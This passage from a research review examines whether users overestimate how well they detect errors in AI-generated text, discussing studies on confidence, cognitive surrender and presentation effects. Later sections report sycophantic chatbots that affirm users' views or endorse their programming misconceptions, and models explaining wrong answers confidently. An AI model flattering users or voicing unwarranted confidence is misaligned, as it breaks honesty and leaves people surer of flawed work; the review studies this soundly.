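The students had also rated how well they monitor their own thinking, which is closer to a belief about checking, but this rating did not predict the catch rate either. Students who rated themselves one point higher on the five-point scale caught on average 0.7 percentage points more of the errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. General self-ratings like this one may be little help in deciding whose checking to rely on.

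Fan and Chang did not ask students how many of the 12 errors they thought they had caught, or how confident they were in each mark, so the study does not show overestimation, as they acknowledge. They add that students might well have reported low confidence if asked. Their results show only that two impressions of the work and one general self-rating gave almost no indication of how many errors students caught.

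Deutsch and Oca asked students to rate their general ability to detect AI hallucinations and to rate their confidence in each of the four verdicts on a three-point scale. Students gave most verdicts the highest rating, whether they were right or wrong. They accepted a wrong solution six times, several of those times with high confidence. That suggests poor metacognitive sensitivity, but six cases are too few to measure it.

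Students who rated their detection ability higher tended to judge fewer solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.30), though a result this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Frequent users of AI also did worse (a correlation of −0.36, which would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time). Deutsch and Oca interpret both results as showing that these students were less accurate at detecting hallucinations. But the score counts all four verdicts, and 16 of the 22 wrong verdicts were rejections of correct solutions. The confident students and the frequent users may have been more suspicious of correct solutions rather than worse at detecting hallucinations.

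Most of these students also had little room to overestimate how many errors they caught. There were only six misses in all, so at least 32 of the 38 students caught both errors.

In a larger experiment, people were less confident in their judgments when the answer they were judging was wrong. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans nine general-knowledge questions, each with an answer from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three of the answers were genuine, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and their confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third group did their own searches.

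| | Genuine | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated accuracy** | | | |
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results provided | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| **Confidence in the rating** | | | |
| No search results | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Results provided | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

Without search results, people rated slightly wrong answers only about a third of a point below genuine ones. Search results made the difference larger, but slightly wrong answers still scored about 3.4, even though roughly nine in ten of the results contained a correct answer. All three groups were least confident about the slightly wrong answers, which were also the hardest to judge, so people seem to have had some sense of when their judgement was unreliable.

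This is evidence that users have some awareness of their mistakes, but it can't show whether they overestimate themselves, because a confidence rating of 3.5 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any percentage of correct judgements. It's also unclear what accuracy rating a slightly wrong answer should get, since much of it is true. Being unsure may lead a person both to choose a middling accuracy rating and to report low confidence.

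Differences between people are a better sign of misplaced confidence. Participants who said they enjoy thinking hard were more confident in their ratings of all three kinds of answer. They rated the badly wrong answers lower than other participants did, but not the slightly wrong ones, so their extra confidence did not reflect better judgment of subtle errors.

People may also misjudge how much an aid improves their checking. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions using AI-generated answers, many with planted errors, and the documents behind them. GPT-5 wrote the answers and flagged suspicious sentences. Participants got 78.1% of the questions right without highlighting, 84.4% with highlighting in one colour, 87.5% with different colours for different kinds of error, and 86.9% when the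 tool also explained its suspicions. Yet they tended to rank the versions with more information, including the explanations, as more useful. The difference between the last two accuracy figures is too small to conclude that explanations don't help. Participants also ranked the aids, not their own performance, so the study offers at most a hint that people can overestimate how much an aid helps them.

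### Confidence in related tasks

Researchers have compared confidence with accuracy more often for fake images, video and authorship than for errors in AI text. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people tried to recognise deepfakes (AI-generated or altered video and audio) from two collections, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy on both. More confident people did better on one collection but not on the other. The researchers asked people how confident they were only once per collection, after two rounds of judgements, and they warn against treating the result as a full test of calibration.

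Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one GPT-4o had written. Participants who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, so their confidence would have misled them about which answers to recheck. The task tested whether they could recognise AI writing, which is a different skill from finding errors in it.

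By contrast, participants' confidence tracked their accuracy in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where laypeople tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones that might serve as evidence in court. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 to 82% at a confidence of 7, the top of the scale. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 20 percentage points. Although the paper describes the participants as well calibrated, the rise in accuracy is better evidence of metacognitive sensitivity, the tendency to be more confident when correct than when wrong.

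Faulty arguments are closer to what the psychologist has to check. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) rated hasty generalisations, which draw broad conclusions from too few cases, relatively high for logic, but they were less confident in those ratings. They may have sensed a problem without being able to name it. If so, a user could approve an overgeneralised claim about naps despite a doubt that would have justified opening the source.

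People can also judge quite well whether they know something. Tibbs, Tuvilleja and Reck (2026), in *Self-reported certainty in engineering students’ knowledge of bioinstrumentation*, gave short quizzes to 31 students in a laboratory course. Certainty was a reliable guide to correctness on 11 of the 13 questions they analysed, and for six of them the area under the curve was above 0.8, compared with 0.64 for the psychologist. However, the students were judging their answers to questions about their own course material, so the study concerns the second of the three beliefs (that one's own answer is right). People who can judge this well may still not know when they have overlooked an error.

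### Whether people think others are more easily fooled

Users may also believe that they are better than other people at noticing when AI output is false. Communication researchers call a related belief the third-person effect: people expect media to influence others more than themselves. They have applied the concept to AI-generated misinformation in the news and on social media. Such misinformation differs from errors in an answer the user asked for, because it may be deliberately misleading and readers may not know that AI produced it.

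Findings are mixed on whether people think they are less vulnerable than others to AI-generated content. In *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, researchers interviewed 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain in 2024. The participants admitted that AI-generated content could fool them but thought other people were more vulnerable. Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, analysed 726 questionnaires and found that respondents recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them too.

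Neither study shows overplacement, because that would require test scores. The 45 news users were digitally engaged and may really be harder to fool than the average person. Someone who thinks she is as vulnerable as everyone else may actually be more or less vulnerable.

The studies of error detection did not test whether users rank themselves above or below others. In a follow-up survey in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen told some students how few of their peers had found the error, but asked about confidence and worry, not how students ranked themselves. Users will probably place themselves below others if finding errors in AI text feels hard, as people did on Moore and Healy's hard tasks, but they may place themselves above others if the smooth text makes it feel easy.

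### Direct, indirect and contrary evidence

None of these studies gives direct evidence of overestimation, because none compared how many errors people thought they had caught in an AI tool's work with how many they actually caught. *Fooling the Mind Twice* uses the most similar method, comparing overall confidence with overall accuracy, but its participants were looking for deepfakes. Deutsch and Oca are closest in subject.

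| Study | What people judged about themselves or their work | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Chang | Satisfaction, quality of their output, general monitoring | Indirect: these judgements did not track the catch rate |
| Deutsch and Oca | Detection ability, confidence in each verdict | Mixed: some confident mistakes, but few missed errors |
| Dang and Nguyen | Nothing comparable during the task | Indirect: most students missed an error that affected their grade |
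| Nahar and colleagues | Confidence in each rating | Partly contrary: less confidence about wrong answers |
| Kamei and colleagues | Usefulness of checking aids | Indirect and weak |
| *Fooling the Mind Twice* | Confidence for each collection | Supports overestimation, but for deepfakes |
| Milička and colleagues | Confidence in guesses about authorship | Indirect: most errors at the highest confidence |
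| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Confidence in judgements of photographs | Contrary, but from another task |
| *Label Over Logic?* | Confidence in ratings of arguments | Contrary: some doubt about flawed arguments |
| Tibbs and colleagues | Certainty about their own answers | Contrary, but about a different belief |
| Fu and Li | Vulnerability to AI-generated misinformation | Contrary to overplacement, without a test |

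Most of the contrary evidence is about whether people feel less sure when they are wrong. People can feel less sure in those cases and still overestimate how many errors they catch, as the psychologist did.

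## Why confidence rises when people work with AI

People who answer questions with an AI tool are usually more confident in their answers than people who answer alone. This is reasonable when the tool improves the answers, but in experiments confidence also rose when the tool was wrong half the time, and even when it was almost never right. Most of these experiments measured how sure people were that their own answers were right. This matters for error detection because a user who is sure of an answer has little reason to check it for the tool's mistakes.

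### When the tool improves people's answers

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the journal article "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser", reports a study in which 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Each question appeared next to a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message. At the end, they estimated how many questions they had got right.

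On average, they got 13.0 questions right but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same questions without AI. The tool therefore seems to have helped a good deal, though less than its users thought.

Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second study with 452 people, which had its own group without AI. They also promised a bonus of £0.50 for an accurate estimate, in case people in the first study had simply not bothered to think about their scores. (They paid it to everyone in the end.)

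| | Right answers out of 20 | Estimated right answers | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Even with the bonus, people with and without AI overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, because the tool raised both scores and estimates by about three and a half questions. This is hard to reconcile with how others have presented the work. The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, blames AI, and *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) says that AI can distort people's ability to assess their performance. The first study did find a stronger tendency to overestimate among AI users, but only in comparison with the older sample. The second study is the better test because it recruited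 both groups in the same way.

Confidence in individual answers rose less than accuracy did. Mean confidence was roughly 85 out of 100 with the tool and 75 without it, calculated from the paper's averages for right and wrong answers. Accuracy was 67% with the tool and 49% without it. The confidence scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a score of 85 doesn't necessarily mean an 85% chance of being right. Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, was similarly low in both groups, with an area under the curve of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without.

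People who have worked with AI can also underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item final test. The AI-only group got an average of 0.53 more items right than they had predicted, and the group without AI got 0.93 more. The differences among the study's five groups could be due to chance. Predicting a test score is different from judging finished work, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI always makes people overconfident.

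### Where the high estimates come from

Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first study expected to get 16.0 questions right with the tool's help. Afterward, they estimated that they had got 16.5 right, but their actual score was 13.0. In Moore and Healy's account, people combine their expectation with a rough impression of how the task went, which would explain an estimate close to 16.0. If this account is right, the estimate rose because participants' impression was even better than their expectation.

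Working with the tool seems to have raised participants' opinion of it. Beforehand, they guessed on average that GPT-4o would get 16.5 of the 20 questions right on its own. Afterwards, having seen its answers to all 20 without finding out how many were wrong, they guessed 17.7. A few implausible entries probably distort both averages, but the guesses also rose in groups without such entries. GPT-4o's actual average over 100 runs was 13.65.

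Someone who copies a tool's answers and believes that 17 or 18 of them are right will expect a score of about 17. Fernandes and colleagues counted 145 of 246 participants who described relying heavily on the tool, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. These participants' estimates of their own scores probably came from their belief that the tool was accurate.

AI tools may also take away the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people doubt themselves. A person who struggles with a logic problem for five minutes knows that she might have got it wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers weaken this signal, so that people accept an answer instead of verifying it. That would fit another result from the law-school questions, where participants thought, on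 average, that they had done better than 69% of the other participants, who all had the same tool. The true average has to be about 50%, so this is overplacement. People usually place themselves too low on hard tasks, so the overplacement suggests that the test did not feel very hard.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies, and they did not score any better. These correlations are weak, accounting for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. The knowledge was also self-reported, so people who rate themselves generously on everything could have produced the correlation. Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI. Doing so could have shown whether people who rate their knowledge highly also overestimate themselves more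 when they work alone.

### When the tool is wrong half the time

GPT-4o happened to get about a third of the law-school questions wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead controlled when the tool was wrong. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. For example, if a pen and a notebook cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, many people first think the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

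Participants could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short, confident explanation either way. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 had access to it and got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Compared with working without AI, accuracy was 25 points higher when the tool was accurate and 14 points lower when it was faulty (the paper's abstract gives 15). These figures include questions on which people never opened the chat, as they consulted the tool on slightly more than half of the questions.

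People with the tool rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0%, 11.7 points higher than the 65.3% reported by people without it. Since the tool was wrong about half the time, its users got about 51% right overall, only 5 points more than people working alone. Confidence rose more than accuracy, and it was not reliably lower among people who had received more wrong answers from the tool.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate for better tools. If people behaved the same way and stayed equally confident, accuracy would rise by more than confidence once the tool was wrong less than about a third of the time. With a tool that was never wrong, users would gain 25 points in accuracy and 12 in confidence, leaving them less overconfident than people working alone. The experiment's result therefore depends on the error rate that Shaw and Nave chose, and does not show that AI help generally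 raises confidence more than accuracy.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI tool's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the result. In their first experiment, people who consulted the tool followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

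The paper also reports that people surrendered in 73.2% of cases. That figure pools data from all three experiments and a small online version of the first, including the conditions in which Shaw and Nave tried to change people's behaviour.

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers followed, when people consulted the tool |
|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% |
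| Second, 30 seconds per question | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 57.7% |
| All pooled | 73.2% |

The "about 80%" figure comes from people in two of the experiments who were under no special pressure and had no special rewards. The 73% figure is an average that the bonus and feedback lowered. Both figures exclude the questions on which people ignored the tool, which were nearly half of the total.

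Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove surrender. In the first experiment, people without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, and the tool's wrong answers were tempting, so some participants would have given them anyway. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the tool changed people's minds. In the second experiment, people without a time limit got 46.9% of questions right when they had no tool. Those who consulted it at least twice got only 20.4% right when it was faulty. The tool's mistakes seem to have turned about a quarter of these frequent users' answers from right to wrong.

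The 30-second limit lowered accuracy without AI to 32.6%, but people followed the tool's wrong answers about as often as before. When the tool was accurate, frequent users still got 71.3% right under the limit, far more than people did alone with unlimited time. Deferring to the tool can help someone in a hurry if the tool is right.

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the tool's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and 7.8% of its right answers, compared with 12.4%. If a rejected wrong answer counts as a hit and a rejected right answer as a false alarm, d′ rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, close to the psychologist's 1.24. The bonus and feedback therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making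 them more suspicious.

Even so, these participants got only 45.5% right when the tool was faulty, compared with 64.2% without it. Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so they cannot say which of them helped. The psychologist will get no such feedback on her nap review, since nobody tells her whether she judged each sentence correctly.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to reject those answers and answer correctly.

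### When the tool is almost never right

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether an AI tool makes people less willing to decline to answer when they are in doubt. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the company StepFun, answered the questions wrong almost every time.

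In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult an AI tool declined 6%. The live tool had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so in Study 1b the researchers showed prerecorded wrong answers instead. People then answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

In these two studies, participants faced no penalty for declining to answer or for guessing. Some participants in the other three therefore earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Studies 3 and 4 reminded them of these rules at every question, and Study 4 also displayed the tool's answer automatically, as many search engines now do.

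| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people who had the tool consult it somewhat less (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and get more answers right. Money had a much smaller effect on their willingness to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people say this more often, but that the increase would be smaller when they had AI. The second part of this prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, for instance, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and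 by 6 points with it.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. When no money was offered, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but got 10% right.

Set side by side, the three groups of experiments suggest that confidence depends much less than accuracy on how good the tool is.

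| | Share of questions the tool got right | Confidence, without and with AI | Accuracy, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, second study | 68% | 75 → 85 | 49% → 67% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 50% | 65 → 77 | 46% → 51% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no money | Almost none | 30 → 76 | 28% → 10% |

The rows differ in the questions used and in how people were asked about their confidence, so small differences between them mean little. But people whose tool was nearly always wrong were about as confident as people whose tool was right half the time. Most of them probably judged the tool by what they expected of AI in general, because they had no quick way to judge each answer.

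### Whether it is reasonable to follow the tool

A user who cannot tell which of a tool's answers are wrong does best to follow it if it is right more often than she is. By this rule, even copying its answers without checking them would have been sensible in some of these experiments. GPT-4o working alone scored slightly higher on the law-school questions than the people who used it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a tool that was right half the time did a little better than people without AI. Shaw and Nave accept this point and describe cognitive surrender as "not inherently irrational".

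Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence by choosing questions that the tool almost always gets wrong, since delegating those questions brings no benefit. I don't think the design quite rules it out.

How reasonable the participants' choices were depends on what they could have known, and they did not know that the researchers had picked questions the tool would fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. A confidence of 76 might have been about right for tools like these. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the tool is usually correct.

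Given how confident participants were, answering was a sensible choice. Those who had both AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average. Someone with that chance of being right would gain almost 5 cents per question by answering and nothing by declining. But these participants were right only 17% of the time, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with a loss of about 1 cent for people without the tool.

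A good reply to this defence is that people with the tool gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some of them must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have worked out. People with the tool got more right when money was at stake, although its answers were just as bad, so they evidently had some idea of when to trust their own memory but did not always use it.

The defence also does not justify the high estimates on the law-school questions. Copying GPT-4o's answers was reasonable, but believing that 16 or 17 of them were right was a mistake. A tool that is "usually accurate" may be accurate only on some tasks. The psychologist's tool could get nearly every well-known fact about sleep right and still often cite papers that do not support its claims, as leading models did in Onweller and colleagues' tests.

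### Confidence in answers and confidence in checking

None of the three research groups asked people how many of the tool's errors they thought they had caught. A user can be sure of an answer because she trusts the tool, without having any opinion about her own checking. The law-school study suggests that many participants were in this position. On average, they guessed that GPT-4o would get 17.7 questions right alone, which was an overestimate, and that they had got 16.5 right with its help. If they had believed that they were catching and fixing its mistakes, they should have put their own score above the tool's.

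Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closer to measuring error detection, because participants rated their confidence after every answer. They were somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer, but their confidence was about the same whether the tool had been right or wrong. A user who rechecks only the answers she feels unsure about would therefore miss many of the tool's errors.

Shaw and Nave could have tested whether these participants overestimated their ability to detect errors by asking them at the end how many of the tool's wrong answers they had spotted. In the first experiment, the true figure was about one in five of the wrong answers they saw.

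### Dunning–Kruger or decoupling

A popular idea is that AI strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect, by letting people with little skill produce work that looks skilled. The law-school studies do not support it. In the first one, the lowest-scoring group did overestimate most, getting 10.8 right and estimating 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 right and estimated 17.7. But people near the top of a 20-point scale have less room to overestimate, so Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that allows for this:

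estimated share right = Φ((skill + b) / σ)

Φ is the inverse of the function z from signal detection theory and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The parameter b measures how far the group as a whole overestimates itself, and σ measures how weakly estimates follow skill. If σ is 1, everyone's estimate is too high by the same amount on the skill scale. If σ is larger, weak performers overestimate more than strong ones, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Without AI, σ was 1.78 in the older sample and 1.53 in the second study. With AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1.

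Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that "decoupling" describes such results better. Koch distinguishes four things that people often confuse: the quality of the work, the person's understanding, their self-assessment, and the accuracy of that self-assessment. An AI tool improves the work quickly but improves understanding much less. People then judge themselves by the work, so their self-assessment rises without becoming more accurate, and perhaps becomes less accurate. Koch also cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better at mathematics practice with a GPT-4 tutor, but 17% worse than other students in a later test without it.

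Koch's paper synthesizes other people's studies and has no new data. Koch is right that AI did not make the Dunning–Kruger pattern steeper, and the distinction between good work and good understanding is useful. For example, the psychologist's four pages of clean prose are weak evidence of how well she knows the sleep literature. But the claim that self-assessment becomes disconnected from performance fits the law-school data less well. In the model, estimates followed skill more closely with AI than without it, although they were too high. Koch's diagram also shows the gap between estimates and scores widening with AI, but the gap stayed the same in the second study.

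Koch's definition allows for this, because it covers cases in which self-assessment becomes less accurate and cases in which it merely fails to improve. That makes the theory hard to refute. A proper test would measure all four things in the same people, but Fernandes and colleagues measured only scores and estimates, not understanding. For now, a simpler description fits their second study just as well. AI raised scores and estimates together, and people remained about as overconfident as they would have been without it.

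### Flattering chatbots

A chatbot can also raise people's opinion of themselves by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, each with 1,019 to 1,183 participants. People discussed a political issue, such as gun control, with a chatbot. The researchers told some chatbots to affirm the person's views and others to challenge them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs instead.

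The flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain. They also led people to rate themselves further above average on several desirable traits, which is related to overplacement. Chatbots that challenged people's views made those views less extreme and less certain. Yet people tended to regard the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. In the third experiment, which tried to separate praise from one-sided facts, the facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

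The experiments do not show that flattery makes people overrate their checking, because political opinions have no answer key and none of the participants had to find a mistake. But they give the psychologist a reason not to ask the tool whether her corrected draft is free of errors. A reply that she has been thorough may make her surer of the draft even though she has found no more mistakes, and she may think the reply impartial.

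## Why users miss errors and do not learn that they missed them

People who use an AI tool every week encounter many errors, but two things make it hard for them to learn how good they are at catching them. First, the features they can see, such as smooth prose, length, citations and a friendly tone, are weak evidence of whether a sentence is true. Second, when they miss an error, they usually don't find out.

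### Length and confident wording

A language model computes a probability for each answer it might give. These probabilities give some information about whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches users.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and used the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. They gave GPT-4o mini trivia questions, then asked it whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The participants never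 saw the model's confidence.

The table gives the area under the curve, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations did so only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

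They also found a calibration gap. They measured it by grouping the estimates by level of confidence, taking the distance between confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging these distances, with more weight for larger groups. The same calculation gives 12.5 points for the psychologist's 40 verdicts on the nap text. It gave about 29 points for people who read GPT-3.5's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' error came from overestimating how likely the answers were to be right.

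Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them so that the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers who expected the accuracy a tool usually has on ordinary questions would understandably have been too optimistic. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because general optimism does not affect the area under the curve.

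In the second experiment, another 179 people read responses that the researchers had varied in two ways. Each response expressed one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and included a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the responses without an explanation had about nine.

Readers sensibly gave lower estimates when the model sounded less sure. But their estimates also rose with length, from bare statements to short explanations to long ones. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a negligible difference. If the effect carries over to longer texts, which this study did not test, a reader may trust a twenty-page research report more than a paragraph from the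 same tool without being any better at judging it.

Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen all three wordings whether the model was confident or not, so the researchers did the matching afterwards. They kept the estimates for "not sure" explanations only where the model's confidence was low, for "sure" explanations only where it was high, and so on. UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study incorrectly describes the wording as already linked to the model's confidence during the experiment. In the selected set, both gaps narrowed for all three models. This result is a simulation, because nobody in the study used a tool whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Users of such a tool might do better still once they learned that the wording was informative.

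Participants' answers did not improve when their estimates did. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reader can use a warning to decide which answers to doubt, but she still needs another way to find the right one.

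Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. One is that developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after it has committed to an answer, so the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer. The study's models are old, and newer ones may express doubt more often, but readers may well still assume that a longer explanation shows more knowledge.

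### Fluency, citations and conversational form

Some users treat length as a warning. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, one student named "over explaining something simple, using big words" as a sign of hallucination. Length can therefore lead one reader to trust an answer and another to doubt it, without either checking whether it is true.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymous models over three rounds. They found that fluent language, clear structure and plausible-looking citations hid errors in meaning. Evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, so they could rate an answer as correct because it was well organised. They relied more on these surface features as the tasks grew denser. The cause is unclear because the researchers changed both the tasks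 and the evaluation forms between rounds. Tiredness, harder questions or a different form could each have made people less careful.

Citations may be especially misleading because they look like evidence that someone has already checked the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust fell when they looked the references up.

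The way an answer is presented can also affect whether users notice errors. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, gave 1,222 people short general-knowledge texts, half of which contained factual errors or contradictions. The same text appeared as an encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot's answer typing itself out, or as a voice assistant's reply. In both experiments, people who heard the voice were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate texts than people who read the encyclopedia entry. For the typed chat, this difference was clear in only one experiment. Brand names such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia made no difference. Participants could not ask questions, so this early work is weak evidence about real conversations.

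A newer experiment found a clearer effect of the chat format. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) had 405 people in Poland rate four health texts from 1 ("definitely not credible") to 5. Two of the texts were true and two were false, including one that promoted urine therapy.

| Format | True texts | False texts |
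|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Chat with ChatGPT | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format barely affected ratings of the true texts, but the chat made the false ones more believable, and the forum did so even more, so the cause is not unique to AI. It may not be the conversational form either, because the forum post carried a username that suggested medical expertise, and the article had a photograph. There were only two false texts, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other claims. How often people used AI tools was unrelated to how credible they found the chat versions (a correlation of 0.01).

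Users may also find it pleasant when a chatbot agrees with them, but agreement is not evidence of accuracy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their mistaken ideas, for one program and a chatbot that corrected those ideas for the other. With the sycophantic chatbot, they corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average students rated them equally helpful and reliable.

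These students could measure at any time how well their programs were working. But each chatbot came with a different program, so a student with a poor score could easily blame the program. Most users of a literature summary don't get a score.

### Errors that never enter the record

Suppose that over a month the psychologist reads AI-written text with 20 errors in it. She notices five: a participant aged 340, a trial dated 2041, a repeated paragraph, a percentage above 100 and an irrelevant sentence about cats. She misses the other 15, which are wrong sample sizes, overgeneralised findings and citations to papers that do not support the claims.

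A user might catch 25% of an AI tool's errors, all of them obvious. Because these are the only errors she knows about, she concludes that AI errors are easy to spot and that she is good at spotting them. Her memory is accurate and her reasoning is sensible, but her record leaves out every error she missed. It would show a catch rate of 100% whether she caught 95% of the errors or 5%.

An occasional correction doesn't help much. If a colleague points out one of the 15 errors she missed, her record becomes five caught out of six, or 83%. She would have to hear about nearly all 15 to get close to her true rate.

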